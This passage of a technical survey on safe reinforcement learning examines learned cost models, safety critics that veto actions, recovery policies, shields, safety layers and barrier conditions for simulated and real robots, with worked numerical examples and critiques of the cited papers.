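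The usual approach is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each recorded episode a cost. It compares two episodes with the formula that Lin and Zhou used for two actions, except that lower numbers are now better. The lower an episode's cost, the more likely a person is to judge it the safer of the two. The comparisons don't determine where zero lies, so people also label each episode as safe or unsafe, and the model learns costs below zero for safe episodes and above zero for unsafe ones. A policy then meets the learned constraint if its average cost is at most zero.

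The labels show whether an episode exceeds the limit, but not by how much. Suppose the limit is 20, and eight out of ten episodes cost 10 while the other two cost 90. The average cost is 26, so the policy breaks the limit. A model that assigns −1 to each safe episode and 3 to each unsafe one orders every pair correctly and agrees with every label, but its average is −0.2, so the policy appears safe.

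Li and colleagues argue that real costs are often skewed. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble, so a few episodes have very high costs. The Bradley-Terry model tends to learn a more symmetric distribution and underestimates the average cost.

Their remedy, a "dead zone", requires unsafe episodes to score above a positive number δ instead of above zero. If this raised the scores of the two unsafe episodes in the example from 3 to 5, the average would be 0.2 and the policy would fail the test. The table compares the true costs of the finished policies, averaged over five training runs. The method in the third column had access to the true costs.

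| Task | Cost limit | Trained with the true costs | Trained with Bradley-Terry costs | Trained with the dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

Policies trained with the Bradley-Terry costs exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. The evidence is clearest on the three navigation tasks (Goal, Push and Button), where the excess was 20% to 35%. On the running tasks, the excess was small compared with the variation between runs. The dead zone brought the average cost below the limit on every task, but it also lowered the reward on all six. On Push, the agent earned about a third less reward than the one trained with the true costs.

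A method can also be far too cautious, as happened with one that learned a simple safe-or-unsafe cost for each step. On Button, its policy had a cost of only 4.26, against a limit of 40, and its reward was negative.

Li and colleagues also tried simply training the Bradley-Terry version against a stricter limit. On Goal, this lowered the true cost but gave a worse balance of cost and reward than the dead zone did. It also requires a known numerical limit, which is missing when people supply only comparisons and labels.

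The dead zone has its own setting, δ, and a value of 2 made the agent too cautious on the tasks where 1 worked well. During training, the method adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share that people label as unsafe. This can miss the error it is meant to correct. In the example with ten episodes, the model already predicts the right number of unsafe episodes, two, so the rule would leave δ unchanged even though the predicted average cost is far too low.

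Li and colleagues assume that people compare and label the episodes without mistakes. If even one unsafe episode were labeled as safe, the model would be trained to assign it a cost below zero. If that episode were one of the rare ones with a very high cost, the learned average cost would fall further below the true average.

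## Learned safety critics that veto actions

An agent can meet a limit on average cost and still take an action that is almost certain to cause an accident, provided it does so rarely. A safety critic instead estimates how likely each action is to lead to a later failure, and the agent refuses any action whose estimated risk is above a limit. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained such a critic for simulated robots that could fall over or drop an object.

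### The estimate and the veto

The critic needs one signal from the environment, I(s), which is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. The risk of an action then follows a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one step through the value of the next:

Q_risk(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

The safety critic's value is 1 in a failure state. In any other state, it is the average value of the next state and action, multiplied by the discount factor γ. Training works as in SARSA because the next action is the one the policy takes, but failures replace rewards. If γ is 0.9, an action that has a 20% chance of leading directly to a failure state and is otherwise harmless has a value of 0.18.

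The veto assigns zero probability to every action whose estimated risk is above the limit, regardless of reward, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic estimates their risks at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. A limit of 0.3 removes the first action and raises the probabilities of the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

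A robot with continuous actions samples several actions from its policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. If none is left, Srinivasan and colleagues' agent takes the sample with the lowest estimated risk. In the most dangerous situations, the agent therefore depends on how the critic ranks the actions, not on the absolute values of its estimates.

On the cliff grid, moving right from cell [2,4] exceeds a risk limit of 0.1 because later exploration may take the agent into the cliff. The same move carries no risk if a veto removes every step into the cliff. The critic should therefore estimate the risk of the filtered policy, but the filter depends on the critic, so the two must be learned together.

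### What discounting hides

With γ below 1, the critic's value is lower than the probability of failure, and the difference grows with the time until the failure. Suppose an action makes a failure certain 20 steps later. With γ = 0.9, its discounted risk is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so a limit of 0.3 allows the action even if the critic is accurate. The value rises above 0.3 only when the failure is at most 11 steps away. By then every available action is above the limit, and rejecting them can't prevent the failure.

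The delay is harmless if the agent can still escape when the estimate crosses the limit. A robot that can stop within three steps doesn't need a warning 20 steps before it reaches a wall. But a drone flying away from its charging station needs the warning early, while it still has enough charge to return.

Small risks that recur at every step can also slip through. Srinivasan and colleagues' default settings were γ = 0.7 and a limit of 0.1. A robot with a 4% chance of falling at each step has a discounted risk of

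0.7 × 0.04 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.96) = 0.085,

which is within the limit. Yet over 100 steps it falls with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98%. A limit of 0.1 on discounted risk is therefore very different from a 10% limit on the chance of failure.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, note that with a discount factor of γ = 1, the critic's value would equal the probability of failure. When they plotted trained critics for several navigation tasks, however, a high γ spread the estimated risk so far from the obstacles that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. Lowering γ makes the boundary between them sharper, but the critic then gives less advance warning of failure.

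### Which errors the agent discovers

When a safety critic misjudges risk, it can allow a dangerous action (a false-safe error) or veto a safe one (a false-unsafe error). After a false-safe error, the agent takes the dangerous action, so the failure can enter its data and raise the estimated risk. After a false-unsafe error, the agent never takes the action, so it collects no evidence that the action is safe.

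Suppose a critic vetoes any action whose estimated risk is above 0.3, and each action either causes a failure at once or does no harm. Action A fails 50% of the time, but the critic estimates its risk at 0.2. Action B fails 20% of the time, but the critic estimates its risk at 0.4. Each trial moves an action's estimate a tenth of the way toward the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On average, A's estimate passes 0.3 after four trials, about two of which end in failure. B's estimate stays at 0.4 however long training lasts, because the critic vetoes B and it is never tried.

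Trial and error tends to remove a critic's false-safe errors (unsafe actions judged safe) and leave its false-unsafe errors (safe actions judged unsafe) in place, so a veto can easily become too cautious. The difference is less clear-cut when the critic is a neural network, because trying one action also changes the estimates for similar ones. False-safe errors aren't always corrected, either. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials may not appear during training, and a wrecked robot can't collect more data.

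Srinivasan and colleagues found that the critic was too cautious at the start of training. It predicted that most actions would fail, so it wrongly rejected most of the safe actions that would have raised the reward. They therefore drew the next action a′ in the training target from the policy without the veto, although their theory calls for the filtered policy. While training the critic, they also had the agent favor actions with estimated risks just below the limit. These actions give the clearest evidence of whether the limit is in the right place, but the agent can test only the permitted side.

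### Learning to be Safe: one critic for later tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues' algorithm, SQRL, first trains a robot's policy and a safety critic together on an easier version of the task where failures do little harm, such as one in a simulator. It then trains the policy on the harder task with the veto in force. An adjustable penalty, like the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, also trains the policy to propose actions that pass the veto.

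The critic learns mainly from recent episodes of the filtered policy. Older data include random behavior from the start of training, and learning from them would make a cautious action look dangerous because reckless actions followed it.

SQRL was compared on three simulated tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), an ordinary algorithm trained in the same two stages but without a safety critic. In the "drunk spider" task, a point with noisy movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer route around them. SQRL's agent fell into the lava in about 1% of cases during the second stage. In another task, a four-legged robot that had practiced running at 0.3 meters per second had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC.

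On the third task, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had during practice. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's lower performance to an overly cautious safety policy, which false-unsafe errors would produce.

In the spider task, the agent went around the lava when the limit was 0.05 and straight between the pits when it was 0.2.

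Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second stage keeps its discounted risk below the limit. The proof needs four assumptions, which they say they did not impose in the experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state and action it has experienced.
- An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the limit.
- The data from the first stage cover everything the agent meets in the second.
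- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

Assuming an exact critic rules out the errors that make a learned veto unreliable. The coverage assumption is also hard to meet, because a robot that runs faster than it did during practice will reach states it has not seen.

### Recovery RL: a second policy for dangerous moments

SQRL trains one policy both to maximize reward and to keep risk low. Thananjeyan and colleagues' Recovery RL instead uses two policies, a task policy trained only to maximize reward and a recovery policy trained only to minimize risk. If the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action is above the limit, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

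The task policy has to learn what happens when its proposed actions are rejected. If it proposes driving toward a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot away, Recovery RL relabels the step by storing the proposed action with the reward and state that followed the turn. The task policy then learns that proposing to drive toward the wall makes no progress on the task. In a test without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed its task. The safety critic instead trains on the action the robot actually took, so its training data never includes the result of carrying out a rejected action.

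Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a da Vinci surgical robot. In the simulations, an agent had to steer around obstacles or through mazes, or lift a red block without toppling its neighbors. In one of the navigation tasks, the agent had only camera images to work from. Guided by an overhead camera, the surgical robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles.

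The Recovery RL paper scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations over all of training, adding 1 to both counts. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and three times as high on the robot. The methods that used a safety critic, including a version of SQRL, all started with the same pre-trained critic, so the comparison supports the use of a separate recovery policy. But the ratio favors agents with almost no violations. An agent with 50 successes and no violations scores 51, while one with 500 successes and 19 violations scores about 25.

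Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation happened. The table lists the share of violations for which it was, along with each task's discount factor and limit. The fourth column, calculated from these two settings, gives the longest warning an exact critic could provide of an inevitable failure. The surgical robot's recovery policy was learned directly by trial and error, while the recovery policies in the other rows plan with a learned model.

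| Task | γ | Limit | Longest warning of a certain failure | Violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps | 27% |
| Maze from camera images | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

In the maze and the simpler block task, the critic had usually flagged danger before the violation. The recovery policy may have been poor, or the warning may have come too late for any policy to help. The figures don't show which, because Thananjeyan and colleagues count a late warning as a failure of recovery. A late warning is a plausible explanation in the maze, where the critic gave two steps of warning. On the surgical robot, every violation followed an action that the critic had rated below the limit,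 so better recovery would not have prevented any of them.

They suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor instead where recovery is hard to learn. That would suit the block task better than the surgical robot task, where the critic raised no alarm.

### Conservative Safety Critics: too high on purpose

Critics that estimate cost tend to be too low, as Gao, Ding and colleagues measured for CPO and PID Lagrangian in 2025. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, had already designed a critic to err in the other direction. They took the correction from Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers the values of new actions, and reversed its sign. Their training loss adds this term to the usual Bellman error:

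α × (average estimated risk of recorded actions − average estimated risk of the policy's actions)

Training reduces the loss, so it raises the estimated risk of the policy's actions, and a larger α raises it more. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average, but it can still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

The limit in their veto changes during training:

limit = (1 − γ) × (χ − V)

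Here χ (chi) is the permitted probability of failure per episode, and V is the share of episodes that failed in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the limit is 0.0002. If V reaches 0.03, the limit falls to zero. The algorithm initially sets V equal to χ, so the limit starts at zero and no action with a positive estimated risk can meet it.

As Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the procedure, the agent samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not any of them is within the limit. Only the ranking of the samples therefore determines what the robot does. The deliberate overestimate can matter more when the algorithm updates the policy, because the estimated risk is then part of a constraint like CPO's.

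That update also provides the bound on failures. With high probability, the new policy's probability of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)².

The last term comes from CPO's bound, and ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage. ζ (zeta) is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate with a limited number of samples. Δ (delta) is the amount by which the critic overestimates the average cost advantage. If Δ is large enough, it cancels ζ and the last term, and the probability of failure stays at or below χ.

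The bound requires a cautious critic, and each new policy must stay within the trust region. The proof also assumes that every action the agent executes is within the limit, which is false whenever the agent falls back on the least risky of 100 unacceptable actions.

It is also doubtful that Δ can be large enough. ε_C is unknown before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use its largest possible value, 2. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, as in the CPO example, Δ would then have to exceed 28. But they cap the estimated risk at 1, so the critic cannot overestimate an advantage by more than 2. The worst-case guarantee would therefore require a δ below about 0.00005, which would make policy updates tiny. If ε_C were 0.02, an overestimate of about 0.28 would be enough, but the designer could not verify that value of ε_C before the update.

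A further theorem shows that if the designer tightens χ in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the training time. Four times as much experience then leads to roughly twice as many failures.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point and a car had to avoid traps in a maze, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or pushing it out of bounds, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. With χ = 0.03, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, including CPO, and earned similar or higher reward. A stricter χ reduced failures further but slowed learning.

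Even with χ = 0, the agents failed quite often at first, and their average failure rate dropped below the permitted level only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors early in training. Like the agent on the cliff grid, these agents have to fail a few times before they can learn what is dangerous.

### Where the examples of failure come from

SQRL takes its examples of failure from the practice stage, where accidents do little damage. The veto is therefore reliable only to the extent that the practice environment matches the real one. In one of SQRL's tests, the four-legged robot's feet had 25% more friction in the second stage than in the first, a mild change compared with moving from a simulator to a real floor.

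Recovery RL pre-trains on recordings that people prepare in advance. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided the gripper toward the red block and added random errors close to it, which sometimes toppled blocks. In the simpler block task, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps showed a violation. Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 steps, which would include about 18 violations at the same rate. It did much worse without pre-training, but stopping later updates to the critic and recovery policy did less harm.

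Recordings of deliberately caused accidents can cover only the kinds of accident that somebody thought to cause. Steering a robot into obstacles provides the critic with training data on collisions, but none on what happens when a cable snaps.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that the agent will make each catastrophic mistake once and try to keep it from repeating any. Their agent stores every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and never takes that action in that state again. Several agents can share the table, so they all avoid a mistake that one of them has made, and the table stays valid when they move to a new task in the same environment.

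On the cliff grid, an agent with such a table falls at most eleven times in total, while the Q-learning agent on the edge path falls about 150 times in 500 episodes. In a toy environment, Shperberg and colleagues' method took fewer catastrophic actions and earned more reward than an ordinary algorithm and several safe learning methods.

If the labels are correct, the table never rejects a safe action. It also has no estimates that could drift and no limit to set. But it can't rule out dangerous actions that nobody has tried, and it is useless if the robot never returns to exactly the same state. Shperberg and colleagues therefore also consider training a classifier on the stored mistakes. The classifier could recognize similar dangers, but it could also reject safe actions or allow a stored mistake to be repeated. They propose using the table to prevent repeats and the classifier to generalize.

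It is hard to find the action that caused an accident. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to disaster. The mistake is the action that enters the chain, because no later action can prevent the disaster. They assume that the agent receives the correct label after each action. Such labels could come from running a simulator backward from the accident, or from an investigation like those that follow plane crashes. For a chain of 20 steps, the labels would identify the action that enters the chain, which a critic with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.3 lets through. The method also assumes that the states are discrete and that the list of catastrophic actions is short enough to store.

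### A filter built from the critic that chooses

Training a separate critic on failures takes effort, and a designer might hope to use the existing reward critic to filter out bad actions. Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, show when such a filter has no effect. They study systems that recommend videos and films, but the argument covers any agent with a finite list of actions. Their filter gives each action a score equal to its gap from the best one,

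g(s, a) = max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a),

and keeps every action whose gap is at most a threshold τ (tau). The highest-valued action has a gap of zero, so it passes any threshold of zero or more. If τ falls below zero and no action passes, the system falls back on the highest-valued action anyway. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action therefore makes the same choice with the filter as without it.

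In cell [2,4] of the cliff grid, the true gaps are 0 for right, 2 for up and left, and 105 for down. A threshold of 20 removes only the step into the cliff, which the greedy agent would not have taken anyway. If the critic wrongly values down at −5, above the −8 for right, the gaps become 0 for down and 3 for right, so the filter keeps both and the agent steps off the cliff. Any error large enough to make the greedy agent choose a bad action also gets that action past the filter, because the critic's top-ranked action always has a gap of 0.

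The filter can still help an agent that explores. With the true values and a threshold of 20, an ε-greedy agent that picks its random actions only from the remaining three would never step into the cliff from this cell. Si and Wei use their filter this way, to limit the options of a policy that chooses at random or a user who picks from a list.

If all of a state's values are wrong by the same amount, a fixed limit on the values can veto the wrong actions, but a filter based on each action's gap from the best value is unaffected. However, the gap filter cannot detect a state in which every action is dangerous, because the least bad action always has a gap of zero.

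Si and Wei set the threshold using feedback from a verifier outside the critic. After each step, the verifier checks whether the filter kept at least one good action. The threshold rises by η(1 − α) if it did not (a miss) and falls by ηα if it did (a hit), where α is the target miss rate and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold has no net change when one step in ten is a miss. If the relevant scores and the starting threshold lie within a range of 1, the average miss rate over 1,000 steps is within 0.021 of the target, even while the critic and policy keep changing. This bound does not limit the miss rate in any single state.

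In Si and Wei's experiments, the simulator that generated the users' responses also served as the verifier. They note that the result of the chosen item alone generally can't show whether the filter kept a good item. A safety veto has the same problem, because the result of an accepted action doesn't show whether the rejected actions were safe.

Unlike the reward critic, a separate safety critic learns from failure signals that the reward may omit, and a high reward cannot offset the risk it estimates. However, if both critics learn only from the agent's own steps, neither has evidence about an action the agent has never tried, and both may wrongly rate it as harmless. A veto on such an action needs evidence from another source, such as recorded accidents, another agent's mistakes, an investigator's findings or a shield computed from a model of the environment.

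Outside evidence helps only if it resembles the situations the agent will meet. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the surgical robot's critic 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of them showing violations, and it still failed to predict any of the violations that occurred during training. A designer can look for such false-safe errors by testing the critic on accidents left out of its training data. Finding false-unsafe errors requires carrying out some of the rejected actions, which is reasonable only in a simulator or another setting where failure does no harm.

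## The safety layer: correcting a continuous action before it is executed

A veto suits an agent that chooses from a list of actions or a few samples. When the action is a quantity, such as a motor force or a valve setting, the agent can often keep most of its proposed action and change it only as much as safety requires. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) added such a correction as the policy's last step in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* and called it a safety layer. One of their motivating cases was data-center cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed thresholds at all times, including while the agent is learning.

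### Predicting the signal one step ahead

The layer works with safety signals, which are measurable quantities such as a temperature, each with an upper limit C. A model predicts the next value of each signal:

next signal ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here c(s) is the signal's present value and a is the action, a list of numbers if it has several parts. The sensitivities g(s), which a small neural network computes from the state, are how much the signal rises per unit of each part of the action. The prediction is therefore linear in the action, even if it depends on the state in a complicated way. The formula predicts no change when the action is zero, so it leaves out drift, such as the motion of a coasting vehicle.

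The network learns from recorded single steps by reducing the squared difference between the predicted and the actual next signal. Training does not require knowing why the recorded actions were chosen, which matters because people or complicated software have usually run such systems. Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and a network with ten hidden units was enough. They also tried recordings in which one random action stayed fixed for a whole episode. Training on these recordings gave more accurate predictions but a worse safety layer, so a low prediction error on the recordings does not guarantee good corrections.

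### The smallest sufficient change

Let μ be the action that the policy proposes. The layer looks for the closest action that keeps every predicted signal within its limit:

minimize ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c_i + g_i · a ≤ C_i for every signal i.

A general solver would have to work through this problem at every step. If at most one constraint is active, meaning that only one limit forces a change, the solution is a short formula. The layer computes a multiplier for each signal,

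λ_i = max(0, (g_i · μ + c_i − C_i) / (g_i · g_i)),

takes the signal with the largest multiplier, and executes

a* = μ − λ_i g_i.

The numerator is how far the proposed action would push the signal over its limit. Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1.0, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the proposed action is 1.0. The predicted signal is 1.3, which is 0.3 too high, so λ = 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2. The corrected action is 1.0 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, which brings the predicted signal down to 1.0.

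When an action has several parts, the layer makes the largest change to the part that affects the signal most. Suppose the sensitivities are 0.4 and 0.3 and the policy proposes (1, 1), giving a predicted signal of 1.5, which is 0.5 over the limit. Dividing this excess by the sum of the squared sensitivities gives a multiplier of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. The layer subtracts twice each sensitivity from the corresponding part of the action, so the corrected action is (0.2, 0.4).

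An error in the sensitivity leads directly to an error in the correction. In the one-part example, the true sensitivity is 0.5:

| Estimated sensitivity | Executed action | True next signal (limit 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

All four estimates rank the actions correctly, since a smaller action always gives a lower signal. But the layer's correction also depends on how much lower the signal is, and with an estimate of 0.2 the layer does not intervene.

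The safety layer does not use reward values to correct an action. If the reward critic ranks actions wrongly, the proposed action will be poor, but the layer will correct it as reliably as it would a good one.

The formula can fail in a corner, where two limits matter at once. Suppose a ball can move at most 0.2 to the right and 0.3 upward, both sensitivities are 1, and the policy proposes (1, 1). The multipliers are 0.8 and 0.7, so the layer corrects only the rightward movement and executes (0.2, 1), which exceeds the upward limit. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems in corners in their experiments. For systems where limits often coincide, they suggest modeling several signals as one, for example by using the distance to the nearer of two walls.

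### The ball and the spaceship

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target along a line of length 1 or inside a cube with sides of length 1. In the other two, it controlled the thrust of a spaceship that had to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ended immediately if the ball left its region or the spaceship touched a wall. To allow for inertia, the layer began correcting actions when the ball came within 0.1 of its boundary or the spaceship came within 0.05 of a wall.

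The learning algorithm was DDPG, a standard actor-critic method for continuous actions. With the safety layer, it never violated a constraint in ten runs on each of the four tasks. It also learned faster, and on the spaceship tasks only the version with the layer learned to reach the target. Without the layer, most early attempts ended at a wall before the agent could find the reward of 1,000 at the target.

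The alternative was reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty whenever the agent comes too close to a boundary. The penalty was 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for the penalized zone, from 0.08 to 0.23. With every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. The best width differed from task to task with no clear pattern. On the spaceship tasks, shaping made the results worse and led to highly negative returns.

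The count of zero covers only the evaluation episodes that followed each training episode. It leaves out the random episodes used to collect the model's training data. Those episodes ended whenever the agent crossed a boundary. On a real cooling system, a backup controller would have to take over at those crossings, and Dalal and colleagues assume that one exists.

### A vehicle that can no longer brake

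A one-step prediction is enough when the next action can still undo the danger. This is true of the ball because the agent sets its velocity directly, but not of a heavy vehicle.

A vehicle at position p is moving at speed v towards a wall at p = 1, and its brakes can reduce the speed by at most 1 per second. Stopping takes a distance of v²/2, so at speed 1 the vehicle must start to brake by p = 0.5. Suppose the layer perfectly predicts the position 0.1 seconds ahead. At p = 0.6 and speed 1, the next position is about 0.7 whatever the acceleration, so the layer accepts any acceleration, although a collision is already inevitable. If the vehicle coasts to p = 0.9, its next position is 1.0 + 0.005a, where a is its acceleration, and the layer only prevents it from speeding up. One step later, the vehicle is at the wall with its speed unchanged, and the formula gives an acceleration of −20, which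 is twenty times what the brakes can deliver.

A fixed safety margin is enough only up to a certain speed. A margin of 0.05 is enough to stop from a speed of about 0.3, but stopping from a speed of 1 requires 0.5, which would keep even a slow vehicle far from the wall. A good limit therefore has to depend on the speed.

### Barrier conditions

Control engineers often use a barrier condition, which limits how fast a system may approach danger. Let h be a number that is higher in safer states, and let γ_c be the lowest acceptable value. The condition is

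h(next state) ≥ h(state) − η [ h(state) − γ_c ],

where η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5 and γ_c = 0.5, a value of 0.9 may fall to 0.7 in one step, then to 0.6 and then to 0.55, but never below 0.5. From an unsafe value of 0.3, the next value must rise to at least 0.4.

This works only if some available action always satisfies the condition. If h is simply the distance to the wall, the condition may demand harder braking than the vehicle can manage. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested such a barrier on the braking problem, with walls on both sides and a reward that drew the vehicle beyond them. The simplified barrier ignored the limit on acceleration and in effect capped the speed at α times the distance to the wall. With α = 3, the vehicle may travel at speed 1 when it is 0.33 from the wall, but it needs a distance of 0.5 to stop. With α = 0.5, the cap is too strict, allowing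 a speed of only 0.25 at a distance of 0.5, where the vehicle could stop even from speed 1.

FAITH replaces the distance with a long-term safety value. Let harm(s) be positive when the vehicle is past a wall and negative when it is inside. The value of an action is the worst harm that will follow if the vehicle does its best to avoid harm afterwards:

Q_h(s, a) = max { harm(s), min Q_h(s′, ·) }.

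This value is the maximum over time, whereas a cost value is a sum, so it has the same unit as the harm. At p = 0.6 and speed 1, even full braking carries the vehicle 0.1 past the wall. The lowest value of any action is therefore 0.1, which reveals the danger while the vehicle is still 0.4 from the wall. A network learns to make the smallest change to the action that brings the value to zero or below. The table covers starting positions from which the vehicle could stay safe.

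| Method | Episodes without a violation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal controller | 100% | −219.4 |
| FAITH | 100% | −220.6 |
| Speed barrier, α = 0.5 | 99.95% | −241.4 |
| Speed barrier, α = 3 | 0% | −187.5 |

The vehicle in the last row earned the highest return only by crossing the wall. When a violation was unavoidable, FAITH braked at once and kept the overshoot as small as the exact controller did. FAITH's value is still a learned estimate, and Zhang and colleagues state that it gives no formal guarantee.

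### A critic that looks half a second ahead

A walking robot's danger is harder to express as a distance, because a slight scuff of one foot may lead to a fall several steps later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) therefore trained a critic to predict whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps, and used its output as h in the barrier condition.

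The labels come from recorded attempts and are 1 if no failure follows within H steps and 0 otherwise. Later failures count less in training because they are harder to attribute to the present state. A second training term pushes the critic's values toward satisfying the barrier condition along the recorded paths. Five critics make separate predictions, and the safety estimate is the average of the lowest 40%.

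The correction has almost the same form as Dalal and colleagues' formula. If the predicted value falls short of the required one by e, and g is the sensitivity of the value to the action, the layer adds

e g / (g · g + σ²/k)

to the proposed action, where σ is the disagreement among the critics and k is a penalty weight, set to 1,000. The layer still looks one step ahead, but the quantity it predicts already covers the next H steps. Disagreement makes the correction smaller, which seems the wrong way round for a safety device. With so large a k, however, it matters mainly where g is close to zero and the formula would otherwise demand an enormous change.

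The layer needs the slope of the critic's values as well as their level. A critic that outputs nearly 1 until just before a fall and then drops to 0 may classify states well, but it leaves the layer little time to correct the action and doesn't show which way to change it. Ju and colleagues found this pattern in SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. When they pushed a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, their critic predicted failures 30 steps ahead on average (0.6 seconds at 50 steps per second), compared with 12 steps for SafeFall. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17.

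On flat ground, the critic also classified fewer unsafe episodes as safe (8% versus 17%) but more safe episodes as unsafe (7% versus 2%). Ju and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 62% for both predictors, which is too low to be consistent with these error rates, so the comparison needs some caution.

With the safety layer, the robot completed more episodes under random pushes than one trained with PPO alone or with PPO and a one-step neural barrier. The difference was largest when disturbances were frequent. Under noisy actions, PPO alone failed almost every time, even at moderate noise. The results are reported as curves without final numbers, and all come from simulation.

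A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance, while 50 steps made the critic harder to train and too cautious on unfamiliar ground. But the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of five steps, so it is unclear which horizon produced the main results. The critic can also make the same errors as other learned safety critics, and if it overestimates h, the layer intervenes too late.

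### The nearest safe action and the best one

Executing the nearest safe action is called projection. It keeps the change small, but a small change to an action can have a large effect on the return.

Suppose a robot heads for a goal behind a pillar and hits the pillar at any steering angle between 10° left and 20° right. The policy proposes 2° right. Projection picks the nearest safe angle, which is 10° left, because it is 12° away while 20° right is 18° away. This sends the robot into a dead end with a value of 4, although passing on the right leads to the goal and has a value of 9. A linear safety model can't represent both safe ranges, because a straight line crosses the safety limit only once and leaves a single safe side.

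Projection can also miss the best safe action when the safe actions form one connected region. Suppose an action has two parts, a₁ and a₂, whose sum may not exceed 1, and its value is −9(a₁ − 1)² − (a₂ − 1)². Without the limit, the best action is (1, 1). Projection moves it to the nearest safe action, (0.5, 0.5), which has a value of −2.5. The best safe action is (0.9, 0.1), with a value of −0.9, because moving a₂ away from 1 lowers the value less than moving a₁ by the same amount.

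Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, recommend choosing the highest-valued action within the safe set instead. They prove that this gives the best safe policy if the action values are correct for all safe actions. A correct ranking of the safe actions is enough to make the choice. Errors in the values of unsafe actions don't affect this choice, because the safety rule excludes those actions. This matters because an agent that never executes unsafe actions has no data about them. The learning update must also take its maximum over only the safe actions in the next state.

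Projection requires a good proposed action but no ranking of the alternatives. Choosing by value requires a correct ranking within the safe set, and taking the maximum again favors actions that the critic overrates. Both methods depend on knowing where the safe set ends.

Some filters ignore the reward and the proposed action when choosing a replacement. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) replaces any unsafe proposal with the action that has the highest safety value. For the robot at the pillar, that might mean turning back. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that this kind of switch disregards the task and makes the robot's movements jerky. Its own filter samples up to 200 candidate actions and picks the one closest to the proposal from those above a safety threshold.

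Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, trained a second policy to edit proposals and measured the size of an edit by the reward value it loses:

max(0, Q(s, proposed) − Q(s, edited)).

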